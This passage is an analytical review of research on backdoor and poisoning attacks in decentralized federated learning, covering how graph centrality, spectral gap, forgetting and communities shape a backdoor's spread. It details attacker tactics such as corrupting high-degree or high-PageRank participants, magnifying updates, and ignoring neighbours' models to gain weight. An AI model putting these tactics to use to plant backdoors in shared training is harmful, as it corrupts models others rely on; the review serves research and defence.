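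An update crosses at most one edge per round, so the number of rounds it takes to first affect another participant equals the distance between the two. The average arrival time is therefore one divided by the sender's closeness, which is 1 round for the star's hub and 7/4 rounds for a leaf.

But closeness does not measure how much of an update arrives. On a long ring, the first trace reaches a participant five edges away in round five, with a weight of $(1/3)^5$, or 0.4%. Most of the update moves much more slowly, because at each step it is as likely to go back as forward. After 30 rounds, traces have reached participants 30 edges away, but the weight is spread around the source with a standard deviation of only about 4.5 edges.

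Eigenvector centrality is about long walks. In most graphs, as $t$ grows, the number of $t$-step walks that start at a participant becomes proportional to its eigenvector score. Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2014), in *Using Gossips to Spread Information*, connect this to degree in a study of how news spreads through Indian villages. In their model, everyone who has just heard a piece of news tells each neighbour with probability $q$. A person's diffusion centrality is the expected number of times anyone hears news that started with that person, within $T$ rounds:

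$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{j} q^t\,(A^t)_{ij}$$

For $T = 1$, diffusion centrality is proportional to degree. As $T$ grows, its ranking approaches that of eigenvector centrality if $q$ is above $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of $A$. In a field experiment, Banerjee and colleagues found that information spread faster when at least one of the first people told had high diffusion centrality.

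Cumulative exposure has the same form, with $W$ in place of $qA$. The replacement matters because a model is diluted when its receiver averages it with others, whereas a piece of news doesn't get weaker when the listener hears other news. Many long walks start at a participant in a dense cluster, but each has a small weight. Under Metropolis weights, the large number of walks and their small weights cancel exactly, because every column of every power of $W$ sums to one.

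Benzi and Klymko leave betweenness and closeness out of their comparison because neither seems to have a simple expression in terms of $A$. But betweenness does pick up something that the other scores can miss, which is passage between communities. The nine-node graph with two groups of four and a linking participant shows this. With Metropolis weights, cumulative exposure develops as follows:

| Corrupted participant | Betweenness | T = 1 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 30 | T = 60 |
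|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The link | 16 | 0.40 | 3.17 | 7.46 | 25.21 | 51.88 |
| Member next to the link | 15 | 0.80 | 4.04 | 8.17 | 25.21 | 51.47 |
| Any other member | 0 | 0.70 | 3.74 | 7.69 | 24.28 | 50.31 |

The link has the lowest total exposure at first because it has only two neighbours. Its total passes that of the ordinary members somewhere between 10 and 30 rounds, equals that of its own neighbours at 30, and is the highest of the three at 60, when they differ by only 3%. Betweenness is therefore a poor guide to total exposure in short training and makes little difference in long training.

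But the total doesn't show how the exposure is split between the two groups. Five rounds after an ordinary member sends an update, only 3% of its weight is in the other group, whereas an update from the link has 40% of its weight in each group. An attacker who wants to reach both groups quickly would gain a lot from the link, even though it looks like the worst choice when judged by the total.

### The spectral gap

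The 0.8 in the leaf's formula is an eigenvalue of the star's mixing matrix. The largest eigenvalue of any mixing matrix is 1, and it belongs to the state in which all models agree. Let $\beta$ be the largest absolute value among the other eigenvalues. With a symmetric matrix, such as the one Metropolis weights produce, each round of averaging multiplies the overall disagreement between participants by at most $\beta$. The spectral gap is $1 - \beta$. As *Understanding the Influence of Digraphs on Decentralized Optimization* (2023) explains, a gap near 1 means a well-connected network and a gap near 0 a poorly connected one.

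The star has a gap of 0.2, so even the disagreement that fades most slowly halves in about three rounds. The nine-node graph has a gap of 0.04, and its slowest-fading disagreement, between the two groups, takes 16 rounds to halve. On a ring of 50 participants, the gap is 0.005 and halving takes about 130 rounds, so 30 rounds of training are far too few for position to stop mattering.

*Improved Convergence Analysis of Topology Dependence in Decentralized SGD* (Takezawa, Koloskova and Stich, 2026) defines the gap slightly differently, as $1 - \beta^2$. With $n$ participants, this gap is 1 for the complete graph, of order $1/n$ for a torus (a grid whose edges wrap around) and of order $1/n^2$ for a ring. Adding participants to a ring therefore slows mixing greatly.

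The spectral gap is one number for the whole graph, so it can't identify the most dangerous participant. It is also a worst-case measure. Vogels, Hendrikx and Jaggi (*Beyond spectral gap (extended)*, 2023) report that the gap does not predict how well different graphs perform in deep learning.

Takezawa and colleagues explain part of the mismatch. When participants have similar data, their updates differ mainly by random noise. This noise is independent across participants and spreads over all the eigenvectors, not just the slowest. Their bound on the training error therefore depends on all the eigenvalues. They ran a test with 200 participants who shared the same handwritten digits, keeping the gap fixed while changing the other eigenvalues. The final loss rose and fell with the quantity in their bound.

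When participants have different data, the bound still depends on the spectral gap. A corrupted participant that pushes in the same direction every round is more like a participant with different data than like random noise, so the gap should matter for corruption too. The other eigenvalues also matter. If the corrupted participant is equally likely to be anywhere in the graph, the expected exposure to an update $t$ rounds after it was sent is $1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lambda_i^t$, where the $\lambda_i$ are all the eigenvalues of a symmetric $W$.

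### Honest training wears a backdoor away

Cumulative exposure treats a bad update as if it lasted forever. But honest participants' data contain no triggers, so nothing in their training maintains a backdoor, and each round may overwrite a little of it. Pan and Tang model this like an epidemic, in which the corrupted participants keep infecting, averaging spreads the infection and honest training brings recovery. With $s_i(t)$ for the strength of the backdoor in participant $i$'s model,

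$$s(t+1) = (I - \Lambda)\,W\,s(t) + u$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a diagonal table of forgetting rates. An honest participant loses a fraction $\lambda_i$ of the backdoor each round, while a corrupted one loses nothing. The vector $u$ contains the strength that each corrupted participant adds per round and is zero for honest ones. If the graph is connected and at least one honest participant forgets, the strengths settle at

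$$s^* = \big(I - (I - \Lambda)W\big)^{-1} u = u + (I-\Lambda)W u + \big((I-\Lambda)W\big)^2 u + \dots$$

The series sums walks of every length, as cumulative exposure does, but honest training now reduces a walk's contribution at every step through an honest participant.

This inverse closely resembles Katz centrality, a score from the early 1950s that counts all walks from a participant but multiplies each by $\alpha$ for every step. The scores are $(I - \alpha A)^{-1}$ applied to a vector of ones. Benzi and Klymko prove that the Katz ranking approaches the degree ranking when $\alpha$ is small and the eigenvector centrality ranking as $\alpha$ rises to $1/\lambda$. Similarly, if everyone forgets quickly and at the same rate, the first step dominates, and if everyone forgets slowly, the ranking approaches that of the long-run weights.

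Pan and Tang also bound the strength at an honest participant $d$ edges from a single source that adds $u_s$ per round:

$$s_i(t) \le u_s\,(1-\lambda)^d \sum_{k=0}^{t-1-d} (1-\lambda)^k$$

The backdoor crosses one edge per round, so the sum is empty until round $d + 1$. The factor in front of the sum shrinks with distance. (The lemma ends the sum at $t - d$, but the proof gives $t - 1 - d$.) The proof has a gap because it lets the source forget as well, which the model rules out. The bound can therefore fail when a source gives nearly all the weight to its own model, as attackers do later in the paper.

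In the settled state, an honest participant's strength is $1 - \lambda$ times a weighted average of its own strength and its neighbours'. An honest participant $d$ edges from the source therefore has at most $(1-\lambda)^d$ times the source's strength.

The actual decline is usually steeper, because averaging also dilutes the backdoor. In the equation's solution for a long ring with a forgetting rate of 0.3, the backdoor keeps 34% of its strength across each edge, so only 0.5% remains after five edges. With a rate of 0.01, it keeps 84% across each edge, and 42% remains after five.

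### Does forgetting make the hub's advantage last?

In Pan and Tang's model, how fast and how far a backdoor travels depends on whether it can grow without limit. Averaging with doubly stochastic weights redistributes strength without changing the total. Once the strengths settle, the honest participants together forget as much per round as the source adds, wherever the source is. If they all forget at rate $\lambda$, their strengths add up to $u_s(1-\lambda)/\lambda$. In the star with $\lambda = 0.3$ and $u_s = 1$, this total is 2.33 whether the hub or a leaf is corrupted.

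But the leaf only reaches that level by building up a strength of 6.2 in its own model, compared with 1.8 for the hub. If the source instead stays at a strength of 1, a corrupted hub produces a total of 1.27 in the other participants, and a corrupted leaf only 0.38. Limiting the source's strength seems more realistic, because a backdoor that already works on every marked image has little room to become more effective. With that limit, the hub's advantage lasts throughout training, even under Metropolis weights.

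A single forgetting rate is a simplification. Zhu and colleagues approximate how one participant's training step affects others several edges away. Their formula includes the mixing weights and a factor $I - \eta H$ for training at participants along the way, where the matrix $H$ describes how sharply the error curves in each direction. A change to the model fades in directions where the error curves sharply and survives in directions where it is flat. Training on clean images does little to change how a model responds to a trigger, so some parts of a backdoor may last much longer than others.

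Pan and Tang acknowledge that real forgetting is non-linear and call their model of it a first-order approximation. They tested it with 20 participants, plain averaging and a forgetting rate of 0.3, comparing each participant's predicted strength with its attack success rate. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.49 for a language model that classified sentences from medical abstracts and 0.68 for an image model that classified traffic signs. Leaving ties aside, Pan and Tang's model put about 75% and 84% of pairs of participants in the right order, respectively. Distance from the attackers alone might predict the rankings nearly as well, so these figures only modestly support the details of the model.

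The image experiment also shows where a linear model fails. As the attackers magnified their updates, the backdoor's success rate jumped from low to high within a narrow range of magnification, whereas for the language model it rose smoothly. With such a threshold, a small difference in exposure can determine whether the backdoor in a participant's model works or has almost no effect.

Gabrielli and Tolomei show how far a backdoor spreads on a ring when one corrupted participant trains on marked images and everyone else trains on clean ones. The attack success rate at the end of training fell with distance from the source, and the backdoor survived for only some edges in each direction. Forgetting could explain this, but so could a lack of time, since 30 rounds of averaging alone would leave most of the source's weight within about five edges of it. A much longer run could show which explanation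 is right, because the backdoor would keep spreading around the ring unless forgetting stopped it at a certain distance.

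## How rare knowledge spreads from central and peripheral participants

An honest participant with unusual data faces some of the same obstacles as an attacker, because its contribution must pass through other participants' averaging and persist through their training. Experiments with such data therefore show the effect of network position without the influence of any particular attack method.

### Digits that only ten participants have seen

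Palmieri, Boldrini and Valerio (2023), in *The Effect of Network Topologies on Fully Decentralized Learning*, had 100 simulated participants learn to recognise handwritten digits. All of them held images of 0 to 4, but only ten also held images of 5 to 9. These ten were either the participants with the most neighbours or those with the fewest. A participant that learned nothing from the ten would score about 50% on a test with all the digits, so a higher score reflects knowledge that spread through the graph.

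Palmieri, Boldrini and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of network topology on the performance of Decentralized Federated Learning*, repeated the experiment with better-matched graphs. For each scale-free graph they made a random graph with the same number of edges, at average degrees of 3.9, 9.5 and 18.

In both studies, the rare digits spread much better from well-connected participants. When the hubs of a scale-free graph held them, the other participants came close to the hubs' accuracy, almost regardless of the average degree, but a clear gap in accuracy remained to the end when the lowest-degree participants held them. In the sparsest random graph of the 2024 study, some participants were barely above 50% accuracy after 200 rounds. Random graphs have no real hubs, so even moderate differences in degree evidently affect how well the digits spread.

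In the 2024 study, Palmieri and colleagues also chose the ten participants by betweenness and by clustering coefficient, which is the share of a participant's pairs of neighbours that are neighbours of each other. Betweenness gave almost the same results as degree, while clustering made little difference. They conclude that degree and betweenness predict how well knowledge spreads. But their plots show that the two measures rise together in these graphs, so the experiment can't be used to determine which one matters. That would require graphs where the two measures differ, such as two groups joined by a single participant with few neighbours. They did not test closeness or eigenvector centrality.

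### The double effect of a hub

A hub's model reaches many participants, but the hub also averages in many models. Under uniform neighbour averaging, a hub with 18 neighbours gives each of 19 models, including its own, a weight of about 5%. If only one neighbour's model can recognise the digit 7, it contributes only that small share to the hub's average, and the hub then sends the diluted result to all its neighbours. Palmieri and colleagues call this the dilution effect.

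When the hub averages its model with its neighbours' models, it also dilutes what it learned from its own data. That knowledge still spreads well, because a neighbour with only two edges gives the hub's model a third of the weight in its average. The hub also trains on its own data again before sending its model, which restores some of what averaging removed.

Zhu and colleagues propose the neighbourhood reciprocity factor, which divides a participant's influence on its neighbours by their influence on it. If everyone's data were equally useful, this factor would depend only on the mixing weights. In the five-node star under uniform averaging, the hub's influence on the leaves would then be 4 × 1/2 = 2 and their influence on it would be 4 × 1/5 = 0.8, a ratio of 2.5. Each leaf's influence on the hub would be 1/5 and the hub's influence on it would be 1/2, a ratio of 0.4.

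Palmieri, Valerio and colleagues (2026), in *How Network Topology and Data Heterogeneity Shape Decentralized Learning*, explain the earlier findings by long-run weight, which is proportional to degree plus one under uniform averaging. Suppose one participant with long-run weight $\pi$ is the only one to hold a certain class, which makes up a share $p$ of its data, and everyone holds a second class. Then the pull of the rare class on the shared model, relative to the common one, is roughly

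$$R \approx \frac{\pi p}{1 - \pi p}\, r$$

where $r$ is the ratio of the sizes of the two classes' gradients. The formula assumes that participants' gradients for the common class point in about the same direction and are about the same size.

To test this, they gave each of 30 participants ten images of the digit 0, and gave one of them ten images of the digit 1 as well. In their scale-free graph, the best-connected participant had 18 neighbours and a long-run weight of 0.134, while a participant with two neighbours had a weight of 0.021. For gradients of equal size, the formula gives the first about six times the influence of the second. As predicted, the digit 1 spread faster from the best-connected participant than in a complete graph, where everyone has a weight of 1/30, and more slowly from the participant with two neighbours.

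Network size also had an effect, with the rare digit taking longer to learn in a complete graph of 100 participants than in one of 30. The formula gives the digit a relative pull 3.4 times weaker in the larger network, and stretching the smaller network's time axis by that factor made the two learning curves nearly coincide.

These results support the long-run weight explanation, but each comes from one graph and one draw of the data. Participants also took only one gradient step per round, the setting closest to the theory, whereas in the 2024 experiments they made 100 passes over their data. Palmieri and colleagues warn that the formula is not a law about learning time.

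Position had little effect when every participant instead had ten images of every digit, so that nobody had a digit the others lacked. Learning curves on five very different graphs were almost indistinguishable.

A corrupted hub can keep the useful half of the double effect and avoid the other. Suppose a participant in the 30-node graph gives its own model a larger share than the rule prescribes and divides the rest equally among its neighbours, while everyone else follows the rule. Its long-run weight then becomes:

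| Share it gives its own model | Hub with 18 neighbours | Participant with 2 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| As the rule prescribes (5% and 33%) | 13% | 2% |
| 50% | 23% | 3% |
| 90% | 59% | 13% |
| 99% | 94% | 59% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A peripheral participant that keeps 90% of its own model has about as much long-run weight as an honest hub. If it keeps 99%, its weight matches that of a hub that keeps 90%. An honest hub with rare data is therefore a poor guide to the damage a corrupted hub could do, because the honest hub keeps averaging in everyone else's models.

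### Do extra edges help or hinder the periphery?

Palmieri and colleagues report that, surprisingly, knowledge held by low-degree participants spreads better when the network has fewer edges. They attribute this to dilution, since more edges mean that each average includes more participants. The 2024 study repeats the result.

In both studies, however, mean accuracy rose with the number of edges when the periphery held the rare digits, although the accuracy of particular participants fell. In the scale-free graphs, hubs did worse as the graph became denser, because the few models that could recognise the rare digits were mixed with more that couldn't. The other participants, who are the majority, gained from having more neighbours.

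The 2023 result for random graphs has a further problem. In the sparsest graphs, each pair of participants had a 3% chance of sharing an edge, so a graph of 100 participants would have about five with no neighbours, on average. When the rare digits went to the ten lowest-degree participants, those ten would have included the isolated ones, which could not have spread anything. The 2024 graphs avoid this problem because they are connected.

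Comparing matched graphs is more informative. When hubs held the rare digits, the scale-free graph always did better than the random one, though its advantage shrank as edges were added to both. When peripheral nodes held them, the scale-free graph did better only at the lowest density. Palmieri and colleagues point to algebraic connectivity, a measure of how well connected a graph is, calculated from the eigenvalues of a matrix describing its edges. The scale-free graph had the higher value at the lowest density (0.61 against 0.40), and the random graph had the higher value at the highest (8.1 against 4.7). At the middle density, however, the random graph still did better even though the two values were nearly equal, at 2.99 and 3.00.

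The degrees of the ten participants may explain part of the result at the lowest density. A random graph with so few edges usually has around eight participants with only one neighbour, while in the scale-free graph nearly everyone has at least two. The ten therefore started from a worse position in the random graph.

### Communities as barriers

To study communities, Palmieri and colleagues divided 100 participants into four groups of 25 and gave each group two digits that no other group had. Two members of the same group were neighbours with probability 0.5 in one version and 0.8 in the other, while two members of different groups were neighbours with probability 0.01. Since each group had only two of the eight digits, a participant that learned nothing from outside its group would score 25%.

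In the version with looser groups, every group recognised its own digits at least 98% of the time. Accuracy exceeded 5% in only three of the 24 combinations of a group and a digit it had never seen. The highest was 27%, for the first group's recognition of sevens. The group with the fewest outside edges, 15, learned especially slowly. But more edges didn't always mean faster learning, since the first group had 21 and learned faster than the third, which had 24. Exchanging the groups' digits changed the pattern of learning, which suggests that some digits spread more easily than others.

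Denser groups learned even more slowly from outside, which fits the dilution effect. A participant gives an outside neighbour's model about 7% of the weight when the average number of neighbours is 12.5, and about 5% when it is 20.

A rough calculation from the numbers of edges suggests that averaging alone would halve the largest differences between the looser groups about every dozen rounds, so little difference would have remained after the 200 rounds of the random-graph experiments. Local training must therefore have undone most of what participants received from other groups. They made 100 passes over their own two digits between exchanges, which gave them plenty of time to forget the other six.

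Palmieri and colleagues considered this and tried five passes instead. The results looked much the same, so the team concluded that the graph's structure and the relations between the digits were the main causes. But five passes over images of only two digits could still be enough to make a model forget the other digits, so the test doesn't rule out forgetting. A run with a single gradient step per round would be more convincing.

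Digits missing from a participant's data are unusually easy for its model to forget. A participant that has only zeros and ones learns to label every image "zero" or "one", which directly conflicts with what a neighbour's model has learned about sevens. Training on clean images doesn't conflict with a backdoor in this way, because the images contain no trigger. The barrier between communities could therefore be weaker for a backdoor than for an honest group's digits.

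### When the rare data are a backdoor

Sakarvadia and colleagues describe their work as a study of out-of-distribution data, meaning data unlike the other participants' data. They explain in the appendix that these data are backdoored samples. One participant puts a red square in the top left corner of 10% of its training images and relabels those images as class 0. In a version with number sequences, the trigger is the number 100, and the model learns to continue with 2s.

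The accuracy they measure on out-of-distribution data is therefore close to an attack success rate. The main difference is that their measure includes images that already belonged to class 0, so a clean model would score about 10% on a dataset with ten equally common classes. They add up accuracy over 40 rounds, so both early spread and a high final value raise the total.

They placed the backdoored data on each of the four best-connected participants in turn, in 33-participant scale-free graphs. The backdoor spread less from the lower-ranked of the four and more in graphs with a higher average degree. Under ordinary averaging, it was weaker in larger networks, as was knowledge of the rare digit in Palmieri and colleagues' complete graphs.

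Tightly knit communities also made it harder for the backdoor to spread beyond them, as they did for digits. The size of this effect is hard to determine because Sakarvadia and colleagues weakened the communities by adding edges between them. The expected number of edges rises from about 86 to about 409 across their settings, and the denser graphs would have helped the backdoor spread even if the community structure had not changed.

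Their main proposal is a different averaging rule, meant to help rare knowledge spread:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{R_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{R_k/\tau}}$$

The sum runs over participant $i$ and its neighbours, $R_j$ is the degree or the betweenness of participant $j$, and $\tau$ is 0.1 in the main experiments. A smaller $\tau$ gives central participants more weight. Compared with rules that ignore position, this weighting raised accuracy on the backdoored samples by 123% on average, with little or no loss of accuracy on ordinary data. It even did better than averaging over all participants, which gives the source's model a weight of only 1/33.

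The weights explain much of this gain. If $R_j$ is the number of neighbours, one extra neighbour multiplies a model's weight by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so participants almost copy their best-connected neighbour's model. Network software often divides this number by $n-1$, which gives milder weights and is more consistent with the finding that data on the fourth-ranked participant still spread well.

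Even the milder version strongly favours hubs. In a network of 33, a hub with 17 leaves would give its own model 90% of the weight, up from 6% under uniform averaging, and each leaf would give the hub's model 99%, up from 50%. Honest participants would thus give the hub the same advantage that a corrupted hub gets by ignoring its neighbours.

Sakarvadia and colleagues acknowledge that their rule spreads malicious data as well as useful data, and they call for safeguards. The rule would also hardly spread rare knowledge from a peripheral participant, since it would give that participant's model almost no weight. Their experiments don't show this because they placed the data only on the four best-connected participants.

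### Following one batch of data

All these experiments compare whole training runs. Zhu and colleagues define influence for a single batch of data in a single round, which makes it possible to see where it goes. Let $L$ be the error on a chosen test example, and let $\tilde\theta_k^{t+1}$ be the model that neighbour $k$ would have had if participant $j$ had not trained on the batch. The one-hop influence of the batch is

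$$q_j\left[L(\theta_j^{t+1/2}) - L(\theta_j^t)\right] + \sum_k q_k\left[L(\theta_k^{t+1}) - L(\tilde\theta_k^{t+1})\right]$$

The first term is the effect on participant $j$, and the sum is the effect on its neighbours. The factors $q_k$ weight each participant's error. A negative total means that the batch helped. For more distant participants, $s$ edges away, the definition adds the change in their error after $s$ rounds, the earliest that the batch could have reached them.

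Measuring a batch's effect on a neighbour directly would mean recomputing the models without the batch, so Zhu and colleagues estimate it. If the batch changes participant $j$'s parameters by $\Delta_j$, the error of neighbour $k$ changes by about $w_{kj}\,\nabla L(\theta_k^{t+1})^\top \Delta_j$. (The published formula has an extra minus sign, which the steps of the proof don't support.) The estimate is the mixing weight $w_{kj}$ times roughly how much the neighbour's error would change if its own parameters shifted by $\Delta_j$.

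For longer routes, the estimate includes the mixing weights and curvature along the whole route. With a step size of 0.1, a change in a direction of curvature 5 shrinks by half at each participant in between, so 3% is left after five of them, compared with 95% in a direction of curvature 0.1.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that influence decays exponentially with each step. This holds for a single route when the factor at each step is below one, but the number of routes grows with their length. Doubly stochastic averaging only redistributes influence, so any fall in the total comes from training.

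On a ring of 32 participants with 512 images each, the one-hop estimate closely followed the true values for two kinds of network and three image datasets, with the best match on the simpler datasets. No such comparison was made for longer routes, so the evidence for the multi-hop formula is mostly its derivation.

Another experiment used a 16-node network in which others gave large weights to one dominant participant's model. The same batch had much more estimated influence when the dominant participant received it than when other participants did. This result is nearly guaranteed because the estimate includes those weights as factors, so it provides little evidence about whether the dominant participant's data changed the others' models more.

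The same estimate can help a participant find a bad neighbour. Zhu and colleagues used an exponential graph of 32 participants, each with five neighbours, and gave one of the five randomly changed labels or very noisy images. Its estimated influence usually stood out from the other four because its updates raised the error on the test example. They show this in plots but do not report a false-alarm rate. A backdoor would probably be harder to find, since its updates need not raise the error on ordinary images, and an honest participant has no marked images to test with.

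## What happens when the most central participants are corrupted

Honest participants with rare data spread their knowledge better from well-connected positions. An attacker can also choose which participants to corrupt and can magnify what they send. In a paper first posted in 2023 and published in a journal in December 2024, Syros and colleagues measured how much that choice helps the attacker.

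In their main experiment, 60 participants learn to recognise handwritten digits from 5,200 images each, and the attacker controls three of them. These three add a trigger to half of their images, label those images as 2, and multiply their updates by ten before sending them. Honest participants average all the updates they receive with their own. Participants communicate over a small-world graph and have 12 neighbours on average.

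### Ranking the candidates

Syros and colleagues picked the three attackers either at random or from the top of a ranking by degree, PageRank, effective network size or clustering coefficient. If $t_i$ is the number of edges among participant $i$'s neighbours, effective network size $e_i$ and the clustering coefficient $c_i$ are

$$e_i = d_i - \frac{2t_i}{d_i}, \qquad c_i = \frac{2t_i}{d_i(d_i-1)}$$

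Effective network size, a measure from sociology, is a node's number of neighbours minus an amount that accounts for links among those neighbours. Earlier work on self-spreading malware had found that nodes with high scores often link two dense clusters, so Syros and colleagues expected such nodes to help an attacker reach several clusters. They also included the clustering coefficient, because a bad update might spread well within a tightly knit neighbourhood.

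The two formulas combine into $e_i = d_i - (d_i - 1)\,c_i$, so among participants with the same degree, the one with the highest clustering has the smallest effective size. In the earlier graph of two groups of four, the participant linking the groups has an effective size of 2 and a clustering coefficient of 0. Its direct neighbours have an effective size of 2.5 and a coefficient of 0.5, and for the ordinary members both values are 1. An attacker choosing the participants with the highest clustering coefficients would start with the ordinary members, whose updates take longest to reach the other group.

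In the small-world graph, the average clustering coefficient was only 0.24, so a node's effective network size was roughly three-quarters of its degree. PageRank is also closely related to degree. Similar results for all three measures would therefore be closer to one finding than to three independent ones.

### Central attackers succeed sooner

Training may stop once the models are good enough, so Syros and colleagues compared strategies for choosing attackers at equal accuracy on clean images. At 90% and 93% accuracy, attackers chosen by degree, effective network size or PageRank generally had about twice the backdoor success of attackers chosen at random. Clustering coefficient worked less well than these three. At 97% accuracy, the attack was highly successful with every strategy.

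Doubling the success rate is a surprisingly large effect for this graph, because its participants have similar degrees. By a rough estimate, the best-connected ones had 16 or 17 neighbours. Three of them would hold around 7% of the long-run weight, compared with 5% for three average participants. If a tenfold update counts like a tenfold step size, corrupting the best-connected three instead of three average participants raises the attackers' share of the total influence on the models from about 34% to a little over 40%. For this to double the success rate, success must have been rising steeply with the attackers' share at that point. Pan and Tang's image experiment showed a similar threshold.

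The gap closes partly because the head start of central participants fades, but under uniform averaging some advantage always remains. The gap also closes because an attack success rate can't exceed 100%, and with updates magnified tenfold, even badly placed attackers can get close to that. The result at 97% accuracy therefore doesn't show that position stops mattering in long training, since a weaker attack might have left a gap.

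The published figures also differ between versions of the work. A 2023 abstract by Syros and colleagues reports 42% attack success with 5% of participants corrupted and a loss of at most 2% in clean accuracy. The later version reports 99% attack success after convergence. Different stopping points or changes in the set-up could explain the difference.

On smaller networks of 30 participants, three of them corrupted, Syros and colleagues saw attack success peak early, while the models were still poor. They attribute the peak to magnified updates, which dominate the first rounds before the honest majority offsets them. Consistent with this, the peak shrank when they reduced the magnification or the number of attackers. But some of the peak may come from the measure itself, because a barely trained model that labels most images as 2 will get a high attack success rate whether or not it has learned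 the trigger.

Results were similar on a harder task, classifying the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. Here the three attackers, again out of 30 participants, poisoned only 0.5% of their data. Clean accuracy reached about 70% after 200 rounds, and the backdoor worked nearly every time after about 100. The attackers' positions mainly affected how quickly the backdoor reached that level, which took longer when attackers were chosen at random than when they were chosen by degree. Syros and colleagues consider PageRank the best ranking for the attacker because the attack spread efficiently and hardly reduced clean accuracy.

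### An attacker who sees a fifth of the graph

A real attacker might not know the whole graph, so Syros and colleagues tested one who could see only 12 of the 60 participants. The visible set started with a randomly chosen participant and grew to include others up to three edges away, with closer participants more likely to be included. The attacker corrupted the three with the highest PageRank among those 12.

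With IID data, full knowledge of the graph gave a higher success rate than partial knowledge at every accuracy level compared, but the final rates were 99% and 98%. This small final gap is weak evidence that partial knowledge is enough, because random choice also succeeded by then. The differences at lower accuracy are more informative. A small-world graph also makes the test easy, since the best-connected of 12 participants won't have many fewer neighbours than the best-connected of 60. In a graph with a few large hubs, an attacker with partial knowledge might miss all of them.

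### Graphs with hubs

Syros and colleagues also compared three families of graphs, always choosing attackers by PageRank. The scale-free graph was the most vulnerable, which they attribute to its hubs, but it was also by far the densest of the three, which could be the reason instead. Its models also didn't exceed 95% clean accuracy within 200 rounds, so when the graphs are compared at equal accuracy, its backdoor had probably been spreading for more rounds than the others. They didn't test randomly chosen attackers on the scale-free graph, so the experiment can't show how much the attackers gained by corrupting the hubs.

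The CIFAR-10 runs suggest that density isn't the whole explanation. The backdoor took hold faster on the random and scale-free graphs than on the small-world graph. If the graphs ranked in the same order by density as before, density alone would have put the small-world graph's speed between the other two. The small-world graph has the most even degrees of the three, and so the fewest unusually well-connected participants to corrupt.

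Gabrielli and Tolomei avoided most of these problems in 2026. Their graphs have similar density, and each has 50 participants, five of them corrupted. Training runs for 30 rounds with Metropolis weights. The attackers train on backdoored data but don't magnify their updates. The table gives the average attack success rate over five runs. Two of the graphs are new here: the dragonfly graph, which has ten fully connected groups of five, each linked to four other groups, and the uneven communities, which are five groups of ten whose members differ widely in degree.

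| Graph | Random choice | Degree | Betweenness | Eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free | 19.7% | 49.6% | 47.7% | 39.2% |
| Core-periphery | 17.0% | 50.4% | 54.2% | 46.6% |
| Uneven communities | 27.2% | 56.0% | 53.4% | 47.1% |
| Ring of cliques | 38.6% | 37.0% | 37.0% | 26.9% |
| Dragonfly | 41.4% | 39.1% | 31.6% | 32.6% |
| Geometric | 32.3% | 29.3% | 19.6% | 14.7% |

In the three graphs with hubs or a core, choosing attackers by degree doubled or tripled their success rate. Random attackers did worst in these graphs because most participants there have few neighbours. So a scale-free graph is more vulnerable than a ring of cliques if attackers can choose their positions, but less vulnerable if participants are corrupted at random, as with a careless annotator.

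The gap remained after 30 rounds, even though Metropolis weights give every participant the same long-run weight. This supports the idea that magnified updates helped close the gap in Syros and colleagues' experiment. But the two experiments also differ in length and averaging rule, so the comparison isn't decisive.

Position mattered much less when attackers only tried to reduce accuracy than when they planted a backdoor, perhaps because the backdoor needs a certain strength before it works at all. On the scale-free graph, accuracy fell by 19.6 points when the best-connected participants were corrupted and by 14.1 points when random ones were.

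### Rankings that do no better than chance

On the other three graphs, none of the centrality scores did better on average than random choice. In the ring of cliques, almost all participants have four or five neighbours, so ranking them by degree barely distinguishes them. Degrees vary more in the geometric graph, but eigenvector centrality did less than half as well as random choice there. The participants with the highest eigenvector scores tend to be in the same dense patch, so attackers chosen this way mostly have the same honest neighbours.

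Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, had already found with a different attack that central attackers can do less harm than randomly chosen ones. Five of their 25 participants trained on images altered to increase the model's error, and ignored all models from their neighbours. On sparse geometric graphs with IID data, honest participants ended with 34.3% accuracy when the attackers had the highest eigenvector centrality and 21.4% when the attackers were chosen at random. Attackers chosen by degree also did less harm than random ones. On Erdős–Rényi graphs, where most participants have similar centrality scores, the choice of attackers made little difference.

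On sparse scale-free graphs, choosing attackers by eigenvector centrality worked best, but final accuracy was only slightly lower than with randomly chosen attackers (19.3% compared with 21.1%). The randomly chosen attackers took longer to do their damage, as expected, because attackers who never listen to other participants eventually prevail from any position. At a medium density, random choice worked best. Choosing attackers by centrality therefore doesn't always help the attack on scale-free graphs, at least when a fifth of the participants are attackers of this kind.

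### When hubs surround everyone else

*Impact of Network Topology on Byzantine Resilience in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Bhattacharya, Helo and Siegel, 2024) tested corrupted hubs in networks of 128 participants, each with 250 images of handwritten digits. Corrupted participants sent models made of random numbers. Instead of simply averaging the models they received, honest participants used either Krum, which keeps the single model closest to most of the others, or the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them.

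| Corrupted participants | Krum | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 97% |
| Best-connected 5%, scale-free graph | 95% | 97% |
| Best-connected 15%, scale-free graph | 89% | 89% |
| Best-connected 25%, scale-free graph | 5% | 15% |

With 30% of participants corrupted at random, Krum still reached 87% accuracy, and the geometric median did about as well. Corrupting the most central quarter of the network therefore did far more harm than corrupting 30% at random.

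The number of corrupted neighbours can explain this. In a large scale-free graph built by the Barabási–Albert method, the best-connected fraction $f$ of participants accounts for about $\sqrt{f}$ of all edge ends. Corrupting the top quarter would therefore corrupt nearly half of a typical honest participant's neighbours, although the share is a little lower in a graph of only 128 participants. Both rules rely on a majority of good models, so they fail when about half the neighbours are corrupted. Corrupting the top 15% corrupts roughly a third of the neighbours, similar to corrupting 30% of participants at random, and accuracy was similar in the two cases. When 60% were corrupted at random, Krum's accuracy fell to 12%.

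In the small-world graph, Bhattacharya and colleagues corrupted one end of each rewired edge, because these shortcuts reach distant parts of the network. With 27% of participants corrupted, they report accuracies of 78% for Krum and 80% for the geometric median, but elsewhere they write that accuracy stayed above 90% in the same case. Attackers on shortcuts did more harm than a slightly larger number placed at random if the lower figures are right, and less if the higher one is. They varied the number of attackers by varying the number of shortcuts, so the graph also changed each time.

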